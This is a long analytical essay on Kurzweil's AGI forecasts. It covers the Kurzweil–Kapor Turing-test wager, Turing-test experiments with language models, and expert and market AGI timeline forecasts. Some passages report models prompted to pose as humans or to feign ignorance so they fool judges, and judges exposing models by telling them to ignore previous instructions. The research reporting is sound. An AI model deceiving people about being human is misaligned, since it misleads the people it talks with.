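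Searle's distinction is useful, but for much of what Kurzweil predicts, only the machine's answers matter. Although a simulated stomach can't digest pizza, a calculator's answer to a sum is as good as a person's. Someone who wants their accounts done correctly will be satisfied with correct accounts, whether or not the machine that did them was conscious.

### Performance and consciousness

Kurzweil had separated these questions himself in the postscript to *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, where he considered three definitions of thinking. If thinking means intelligent behaviour, he wrote, the computers of 1990 could already think in narrow areas but lacked the full range of human ability. If it means seeming to think, the answer depends on who is judging. Computers seemed to think to the children he interviewed, but he expected many adults to disagree. If it means consciousness, there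 may be no way to find out. He imagined machines that would pass every behavioural test, including Turing's, and left open whether they would be conscious.

So Kurzweil and Searle agree that a behavioural test cannot prove that a machine is conscious. Searle goes further, and holds that once people know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness at all. His argument affects Kurzweil's predictions very unevenly:

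| Kurzweil's prediction | What follows if Searle is right |
|---|---|
| A machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Nothing. The Chinese Room could pass too |
| By 2029, AI will perform any cognitive task an educated human can | Nothing, if "perform" means getting the result |
| Machines will say they are conscious, and most people will accept it | It could come true, but people would have no good reason to accept it |
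| Machines will be conscious | More computing power gives no reason to expect this |
| People will live on as software, with backup copies | A copy could act like the person without having any experiences |
| Around 2045, people will merge with AI and multiply their intelligence | They might solve far more problems, but the added programs alone would give them no more understanding |

The first three predictions are about what machines or people will do, so Kurzweil could give each an operational definition, and Searle's argument gives him no reason not to. A behavioural test would not help with the predictions about consciousness and survival as software, and a critic who demands one is asking for something neither man thinks is possible. Searle suggested finding out how the brain produces consciousness and then building a machine with an equally effective mechanism.

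### Several indicators

A forecaster who predicts performance can compromise between leaving "human-level" undefined and equating it with one test. Chang describes how psychologists in the 1950s moved to "multiple" or "convergent" operationism, in which researchers use several procedures as provisional signs of a quality without treating any of them as its full meaning. A forecaster could similarly name several tests in advance and say what result would count as a pass on each.

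For Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, the list might include a long conversation with expert judges, a month's work in randomly chosen occupations, learning unfamiliar software from its manual, and keeping track of facts and promises for several weeks. Each test has a weakness. For example, the conversation rewards pretending to be human, and the occupations chosen might be ones that suit machines.

Some invented numbers show why several imperfect tests can be better than one. Suppose a machine that is not really human-level has a 20 percent chance of passing each of the four tests, and a machine that is has a 90 percent chance. If the results are independent, the chances of each machine passing overall are as follows:

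| Rule | Not human-level | Human-level |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one chosen test | 20% | 90% |
| Pass all four | 0.2% | 66% |
| Pass at least three | 3% | 95% |

Requiring all four tests would fail a third of the machines that deserved to pass. Requiring three leads to fewer wrong passes and fewer wrong failures than relying on one test.

The improvement depends on the tests having different weaknesses. If all four were typed conversations, a machine good at bluffing might pass every one, and the chance of a wrong pass could stay close to 20 percent. The forecaster also has to choose the rule in advance. Otherwise, if a machine passed two of the four tests, Kurzweil and his critics could each cite the results that favored their side.

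In 1990 Kurzweil gave different milestones different dates. He thought machines would probably be able to read and understand a book in the first half of the twenty-first century, and he considered the typed Turing test about equally difficult. He put a face-to-face version, with a robot that could imitate a person, in the late twenty-first century at the earliest. He also wrote that nobody could seriously argue that computers matched the intellectual abilities of the human species until at least a century after the electronic computer was invented, which would be the late 2040s. He now gives 2029 both for the typed Turing test and for AI that can do anything a human can do.

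## The wager with Mitchell Kapor: a Turing test with written rules

Kurzweil has agreed to written rules for only one version of his 2029 prediction, the typed Turing test. In 2002 he bet $20,000 on it with Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet on its Long Bets site, where it is the first entry. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group Kapor helped to found, if he is right, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong.

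### The two arguments

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning Jeopardy, because both depend on retaining facts. IBM's Watson won Jeopardy in 2011. Kapor thought conversation was different because a judge can ask about anything, and people answer from a lifetime of having a body, senses and feelings. Without such experiences, he wrote, a computer "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it".

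Kapor also doubted that a machine could learn what it needed largely by reading, which was how Kurzweil expected it to learn. Kapor argued that most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. For example, someone lifting a kettle knows roughly how much water is left but couldn't easily explain how. If nobody writes such knowledge down, a machine can't learn it from books, and a good judge should be able to notice that the machine lacks it.

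Kurzweil replied in *Bet 1* that written language can express the whole range of human thought, and that a competent judge can move quickly from one subject to another. He concluded that no set of tricks would let a machine without human-level intelligence pass a properly designed test. To estimate the computing power needed, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach before 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain region by region. He thought this was manageable because the useful information in the human genome, which specifies the brain's initial design, takes up only about 23 million bytes.

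In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil accepted that most experience does not come from books, but he expected machines to have real or virtual bodies and to learn by dealing with people. He added that a machine would have to surpass ordinary human intelligence to pass the test, because it has to defend an invented life story, which is harder than telling a true one.

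Both men were partly wrong about how machines would learn to converse. Large language models learned mostly from text, which Kapor thought impossible, and their designers did not copy the brain one region at a time, the method Kurzweil expected. But the bet is only about whether a machine passes the test, so Kurzweil can win it even if his explanation was wrong.

### How the test works

The rules appear in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Kurzweil later recalled that they took months of discussion. A committee of three organises the test. Two of the members are Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, and these two choose the third. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know. Whoever called for the test supplies one computer.

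A single trial works as follows:

1. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours. This takes eight hours per judge, or 24 hours in all.
2. The computer and the foils all try to seem human. Any of them may invent a life story.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. At least two of the three judges must call the computer human.
4. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, which is the middle one of its three, must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

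The computer has to meet both conditions. If one does so before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins the bet, and otherwise Kapor wins.

Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose also that each judge thinks the lowest-ranked candidate is the machine. Judges 1 and 3 pick foil C, and Judge 2 picks foil B. All three called the computer human, so it easily meets the first condition. But it fails the test because its median of 2 is higher than only one foil's.

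If Judge 1 had instead found the computer slightly more convincing than foil B, the two would have swapped ranks. The computer's ranks would be 3, 3 and 2, with a median of 3, and foil B's would be 2, 1 and 3, with a median of 2. The computer would then rank above two foils and pass, so one judge's opinion about the two middle places can change the result.

If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition 9 times in 16, or about 56 percent of the time. (The figure is above 50 percent because a tie counts in the computer's favour.) A machine as convincing as a person would therefore fail about 44 percent of trials, so failing one trial would be weak evidence that a machine was less convincing than people.

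### What the rules leave open

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed that each session would have at least three trials, but they defined a pass for only one. They did not specify how to combine the results. For the perfect imitator, the chance of meeting the ranking condition over three independent trials depends heavily on the choice:

| Rule for the session | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Pass all three trials | 18% |
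| Pass at least two | 59% |
| Pass at least one | 92% |

Kurzweil does not lose the bet if a machine fails one session. He can call for another if he raises the money, although the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to conduct more than two before the final one in 2029. Repeated sessions give a good machine several chances to pass, but they also make it more likely that a slightly worse machine will pass by luck.

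The rules leave the choice of judges almost as open. Kapor assumes a smart judge and Kurzweil a competent one, but the committee selects the judges using its "best judgment". It could choose engineers who know how language models typically fail, or people who have never used one. It could also choose foils who write stiffly or dislike personal questions, which would make it easier for the computer to outrank two of them.

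A smaller problem is that the two men did not say whether a judge must name exactly one candidate as the machine. If judges must, one who guesses will call the computer human three times out of four, and if all three guess, the computer will fool at least two of them about 84 percent of the time. The result would then depend almost entirely on the ranking. If judges can name several candidates, a very suspicious judge might call everyone a machine, including the human foils.

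Some of the definitions are also odd. For example, a "Human" is a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. Using an external computer counts as enhancement, which, taken literally, would exclude most office workers. Kurzweil and Kapor probably meant only that nobody should get help from a machine during the test.

The rules define a "Computer" as any form of nonbiological intelligence, with no biological neurons. The rest of the definition makes clear that this means hardware and software, but the wording still includes the disputed word "intelligence." Someone who shares Searle's view that a program has no intelligence in the psychological sense could argue that no machine qualifies to enter, though the bet is unlikely to be run that way.

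A clause that lets Kurzweil and Kapor change the rules by agreement could matter more. They may do so if they find the rules inconsistent, unfair or impossible to carry out, or if the rules fail to match Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine". Suppose a computer passed by making pleasant small talk for two hours and changing the subject whenever a question was hard. Kapor could argue that the rules had missed Turing's intent, but to settle this the two men would need an idea of human-level intelligence that did not come from the test.

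The clause is sensible, because nobody in 2002 could write rules that anticipated every trick a machine might use in 2029, but it means the definition is not completely operational. While both men are available, neither can use the clause without the other's consent. If either is unavailable, the committee can change the rules. This might happen, since Kurzweil will be 81 when the bet ends.

### Eugene Goostman

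In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that it fooled 33 percent of the judges. He points out that Turing's 1950 paper gave 30 percent as a prediction about the year 2000, not as the pass mark.

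*No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, a 2014 Harvard blog post, argues that passing should mean the judges do no better than chance, whereas these judges identified the program correctly almost 70 percent of the time. They also had only five minutes to divide between two simultaneous conversations.

People congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he rejected the result in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), which includes his own conversation with the program. He asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he had two and added two more. The program answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It also repeated itself word for word and kept asking where he lived after he had told it. The Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result settled the bet, and Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing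 test be?* (2014).

Goostman would also have failed the bet's first condition, because it convinced only a third of the judges and the rules require two out of three. Kurzweil objected that posing as a foreign child in effect restricted the conversation, because it excuses ignorance and bad English. The bet's rules would not have disqualified Goostman for this, since they allow every candidate to invent a history and don't prevent a computer from claiming to be 13. The committee could forbid this when it writes the detailed procedures, whose main purpose is to prevent cheating.

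### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Much better programs have since taken more careful tests. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported the first results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer test.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The typical conversation had eight messages.

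Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose the persona after trying five prompts with seven models. For comparison, they tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

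The figures show how often judges picked the program as the human:

| Program | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges guessing at random would pick the program as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they picked the real people.

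The same model's score doubled when it was instructed to be shy and use slang. Its ability to reason had not changed, so scores on a five-minute test must depend heavily on something else. Judges most often cited a witness's writing style to explain their choices, and much less often its knowledge or reasoning. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the test is "increasingly" a test of humanlikeness. This makes it a less valid measure of intelligence, at least when conversations are short. Kurzweil could reply that he never claimed short conversations showed much, and that he rejected Goostman partly because its judges had only five minutes.

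The results also count against part of Kapor's argument. He expected judges to expose a machine by asking what it is like to be human. In these games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models train on many descriptions of love or the feel of the wind. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. But few judges used these strategies, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

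Judges were also more accurate than usual when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. This fits Kurzweil's remark in 2025 that a machine has to "dumb itself down" to pass. GPT-4.5 could do this when Jones and Bergen described a suitable character, but did much worse when it had to work out how to seem human. The bet's rules don't prevent Kurzweil, or whoever supplies the computer, from writing a prompt for it.

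### More time for the judges

Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new people from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that, with the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent. They picked ELIZA 17 percent of the time.

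LLaMa's score fell from 65 percent in the five-minute games on Prolific to 56 percent in the fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 percent. The extra time probably helped the judges, although different people took part, but they still couldn't pick out the better programs. Kapor and Kurzweil's test would give judges two hours with each witness, 16 times the seven and a half minutes they get when fifteen minutes is split evenly between two witnesses. Two test lengths are too few to show whether judges would keep improving over that time.

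A Finnish experiment gave judges more time and did not use a persona written by researchers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal language. They gave the model the same instructions as the human participants and asked it to write its own prompt. Thirty-six people then played games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, each as a judge in one game and a respondent in another.

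At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The judges did worst when they relied on language. Many assumed that colloquial Finnish or a missing comma came from a person, but the model could imitate both. Questions about the limits of language models worked better. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes also worked slightly better, which gives Kapor a little support. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

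The Finnish games were less demanding than their length suggests. Judges asked about five questions on average, and every question went to both respondents. The program was also told to match the length of the human's answer, which would be impossible in the bet because each candidate has a separate conversation. This helped the program because message length can distinguish programs from people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), another experiment with a mixture of people and programs, the programs wrote messages more than three times as long as people's.

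The result is also imprecise because there were so few judges. Of the 33 who reached a decision, 17 were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 34 and 69 percent. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Jones and Bergen's evidence is stronger because they used larger samples and included ELIZA to check that judges could detect a weak program.

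Other recent tests have covered different abilities. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, human judges were right about 73 percent of the time, so machines were easier to detect by voice than in Jones and Bergen's typed games. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges. Their six tasks included conversation, word association, colour estimation and object detection. Kapor and Kurzweil's test covers only text, so a machine could win the bet for Kurzweil even if its speech sounded obviously artificial.

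None of these experiments used the bet's procedure, so they don't show how a current model would do against expert judges with two hours for each candidate. Dolan mentions computer scientists as possible judges for future research, but they might not have much of an advantage. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, people who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them.

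### Whether agreement can decide the matter

When the host of the March 2025 podcast raised the bet, Kurzweil answered that the Turing test is "not very well defined", according to TWiT's transcript. This is true of the test in Turing's paper, but it is a strange answer about the bet, because Kurzweil had spent months negotiating a definition for it. He then described a different way of settling the question. He expected about five years in which some people would say that machines were passing and others wouldn't believe it, after which everyone would. He thought this period had already begun and would end by 2029.

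In his 2014 essay, Kurzweil quotes a similar forecast he had made in *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, to debunk the early claims. By the time there was "a broad consensus", he wrote, machines would long since have reached the threshold. In this version, people agree that machines have passed only well after it has happened, so their agreement cannot be the definition of passing.

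A survey could still turn agreement into an operational definition, but someone would have to choose whom to ask and what share must say yes. Requiring everyone to agree would be too strict, because Kapor could prevent that by himself. A forecast that 90 percent of AI researchers will say in December 2029 that a machine has passed would be easy to check, but it would be a forecast about researchers' opinions, which could change without any change in the machines. Researchers might get used to chatbots and stop objecting, or they might raise their standards, as people did after computers mastered chess.

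So Kurzweil's remark makes more sense as a second prediction, about what people will believe, than as a criterion for the first. The two predictions could have different outcomes. Kapor might win the bet because a computer narrowly failed the ranking, even though everyone agrees that machines can pass. Or a computer might pass by one judge's ranking and leave most people unconvinced.

By 2026 more people agreed that a machine had passed the Turing test, but not quite in the way Kurzweil needs. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported the San Diego result to readers of The Week as fact. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* would not call the test passed until a machine passed it under further conditions. The headline of The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark. Segersven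 and Henttonen accept that their model passed, but treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can seem to belong to a particular social group.

This is a problem for Kurzweil because he wants the test to show more than good imitation. In 2014 he still believed that the test, with suitable rules, was the right way to assess human-level intelligence. If people accept that machines pass because they no longer think passing requires that level of intelligence, his forecast that they would do so will come true without supporting his prediction of AGI.

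### The bet in December 2026

The bet has three years left, and the Long Bets page lists no winner. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters have put the chance of a pass at 85 percent. The experiments have made a pass more plausible, but they cannot settle the bet, even if everyone accepts their results.

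Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029, as soon as he has a computer he trusts and the money to pay for the test. Three trials would take 72 hours of interviews. Before they began, the committee would have to decide how many the computer must pass.

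## How the forecast date depends on the threshold

The bet with Kapor is about typed conversation. Forecasters usually give later dates for broader kinds of human-level AI, and their dates for two milestones that sound almost the same are sometimes decades apart.

### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest example, a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues in the previous year. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, explains that it asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations.

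- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047.
- **Full automation of labor** arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of 774 researchers gave this a 50 percent chance by 2116.

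The instructions for both questions were to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The dates are 69 years apart, and their order is strange because full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. A plumber's job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than a plumber can do the job. The 2016 wave of the survey had the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers put high-level machine intelligence in 2061 and full automation in about 2138, 122 years after the survey.

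Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made people more cautious. Some may also have imagined physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

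The survey can't separate these explanations, because the two questions differed in all these ways at once. The explanation about physical work matters most for Kurzweil, because only some of his descriptions of the 2029 machine include physical work.

The answers were inconsistent in another way too. Researchers expected AI to need 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Yet they expected machines to be better than people at every task three years earlier.

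Grace and colleagues also varied how people gave their forecasts. They asked half for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first group's forecasts reached a 50 percent chance at 17 years and the second group's at 34 years.

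Some other comparisons from the survey show how large these effects are:

| Comparison | Difference in the 50 percent date |
|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task | 69 years later |
| Asking for chances instead of years | 17 years later |
| Asking in 2022 instead of 2023 | 13 years later |
| Researchers who studied as undergraduates outside Asia instead of in Asia | 11 years later |

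The last row compares different people, and it has the smallest difference of the four.

A survey's date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher is certain of 2030, another of 2050 and a third of 2150. Averaging the dates gives 2077. Averaging the probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, gives a one-third chance by 2030 and a two-thirds chance by 2050, so the combined forecast passes 50 percent in 2050.

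AI Impacts ran a newer wave of its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Researchers in both waves had expected such a result to come more than twenty years later.

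### Current forecasts and their milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

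- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

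These dates assume that it will happen at some point, and without that assumption they would be later. An 80 percent chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, gives a 40 percent chance by 2050. The experts give a 75 percent chance that it happens before 2065 if it ever does, so their overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

The institute also describes the milestone in two ways. Under the definition in a footnote to the same post, the system has to do better than the best people at nearly all nonphysical work. A system better than 95 percent of accountants, lawyers and programmers, but worse than the best of them, could meet the main definition but not this one.

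Panellists were also forecasting their colleagues' future opinions, which is slightly different from forecasting what machines will do. Critics of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had earlier found an error in how the institute presented another question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI about twenty years sooner. In early December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. Their milestone is a single system that can do four things:

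- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot
- score at least 75 percent on every subject in a large set of exam questions, and 90 percent on average
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

It is hard to say whether this threshold is higher or lower than the institute's, because a system could do the work of every accountant and lawyer but be unable to build a model car, and another could do all four things but be unable to run a company's accounts for a month. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small market on a site where people bet play money, gave a 76 percent chance that the criteria would turn out to be too weak. But its creator will decide the answer based on whether they feel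 comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI, so the market compares an operational definition with one person's sense of the word.

Metaculus also has forecasts about conversation alone. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033. That implies a chance of only slightly more than half before 2030, while the site's forecasters gave a machine an 85 percent chance of passing the Kapor bet's test over the same period. The higher figure makes sense because the bet's rules don't require judges who know about AI, and they allow repeated sessions. But 525 people forecast the bet and only 175 the other test, so part of the difference may come from who answered.

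Forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Parity here means that a machine beats at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam on physics, mathematics and computer science. The experts gave about a 20 percent chance of AGI, as the institute defines it, by 2039. Most of them could accept the 96 percent figure without changing their own, though someone who read only the headings might think the two groups disagreed completely about when machines will match people.

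### The same question put to different people

Wording does not explain every disagreement, because people also differ when they forecast the same bet under the same rules. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the Kapor bet 85 percent, while users of the play-money site Manifold gave it 55 percent, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

The two sites also differ on general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria, and in April 2026 Manifold users expected the system in 2036. The gap is partly statistical, because the Manifold figure is an average over dates as late as 2100, and a few very late forecasts raise an average much more than they raise a median. The Metaculus estimate is also eight months newer.

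Anthropic's surveys of August 2026 show the largest difference between groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and mostly disagreed about how fast it would improve.

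"Nobel-level" is a loose term, though. No committee decides which discoveries qualify, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so people could disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes result counts.

In the same surveys, answers within each group also depended on the wording. Only 5 percent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, far fewer than the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery. Over half of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do that much of their own work. Part of the gap between workers and staff comes from the phrase "their current work", which covers jobs as different as caring for patients, driving a van and writing software, so two people who agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 could still give very different answers.

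The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about several milestones, which allows a cleaner comparison. One milestone came from METR, an organisation that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours a human expert would need. Experts expected a system that succeeds on 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, superforecasters by 2028, and the public by 2037. The date therefore differed by up to nine years between groups. Changing the milestone from eight-hour software tasks to AGI moved the experts' date by twenty years.

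| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Computer wins the Kapor bet before 2030 | Metaculus users, November 2025 | 85% |
| The same | Manifold users, November 2025 | 55% |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Metaculus users, October 2025 | May 2029 |
| General AI system, by four criteria | Metaculus users, December 2026 | April 2030 |
| The same | Manifold users, April 2026 | 2036 |
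| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
| AGI, by the institute's definition | Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | US adults, August 2026 | 39% expect it |
| The same | Anthropic staff, August 2026 | 91% expect it |

Experts who read the same question can still give very different forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. Two experts who expect AGI in 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years, would produce an equal split, because each expert's central date is also ten years from their average of 2050. A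 better definition might reduce the disagreement if the experts had interpreted the wording differently, but it would do little to reduce each expert's own uncertainty.

Precise milestones also let people see whose forecasts were better. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

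This record suggests that 2047 and 2050 may be too late, but the evidence is not strong, because a system can master a benchmark long before it can do whole jobs. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Other operational definitions

Some researchers have tried to replace the single phrase "human level" with something that people can measure. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how many things it can do. They proposed five levels of performance above no AI at all:

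| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

A system can reach any of these levels in one narrow task or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue, for example, reached a high level in chess but did not reach any level for general ability. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI.

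"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so the comparison for reading X-rays is with radiologists. This removes one of the ambiguities in Kurzweil's "educated human". His descriptions of the 2029 machine range from roughly Competent (doing the work of a trained person in each field) to Superhuman (doing everything better than anyone). But Morris and colleagues did not supply a list of tasks. Without one, two people could accept the levels and still place the same system at different ones, so the levels still need a procedure for applying them.

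*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is close to Kurzweil's definition in his email to Marcus. It also gives a way to score systems against that definition. The score covers ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and several kinds of memory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored a little under 60, with almost no points for storing new long-term memories.

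The equal weights can be criticized as arbitrary, but changing them would affect only how close a system looks to AGI, not whether it gets there. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories, where it gets zero, scores 90. If that ability were worth half the total, the system would score 50, which is still short of 100. The choice of abilities is a more serious problem, because the theory was built to describe people, and a machine could have all ten abilities and still fail at ordinary jobs for some reason that never arises in humans.

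Gary Marcus preferred a list of tasks. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. The Next Web (2022) gives the stake as $100,000. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to do the following:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what they want.
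2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*, several other people offered to match the stake, but Musk had not replied when the article was published.

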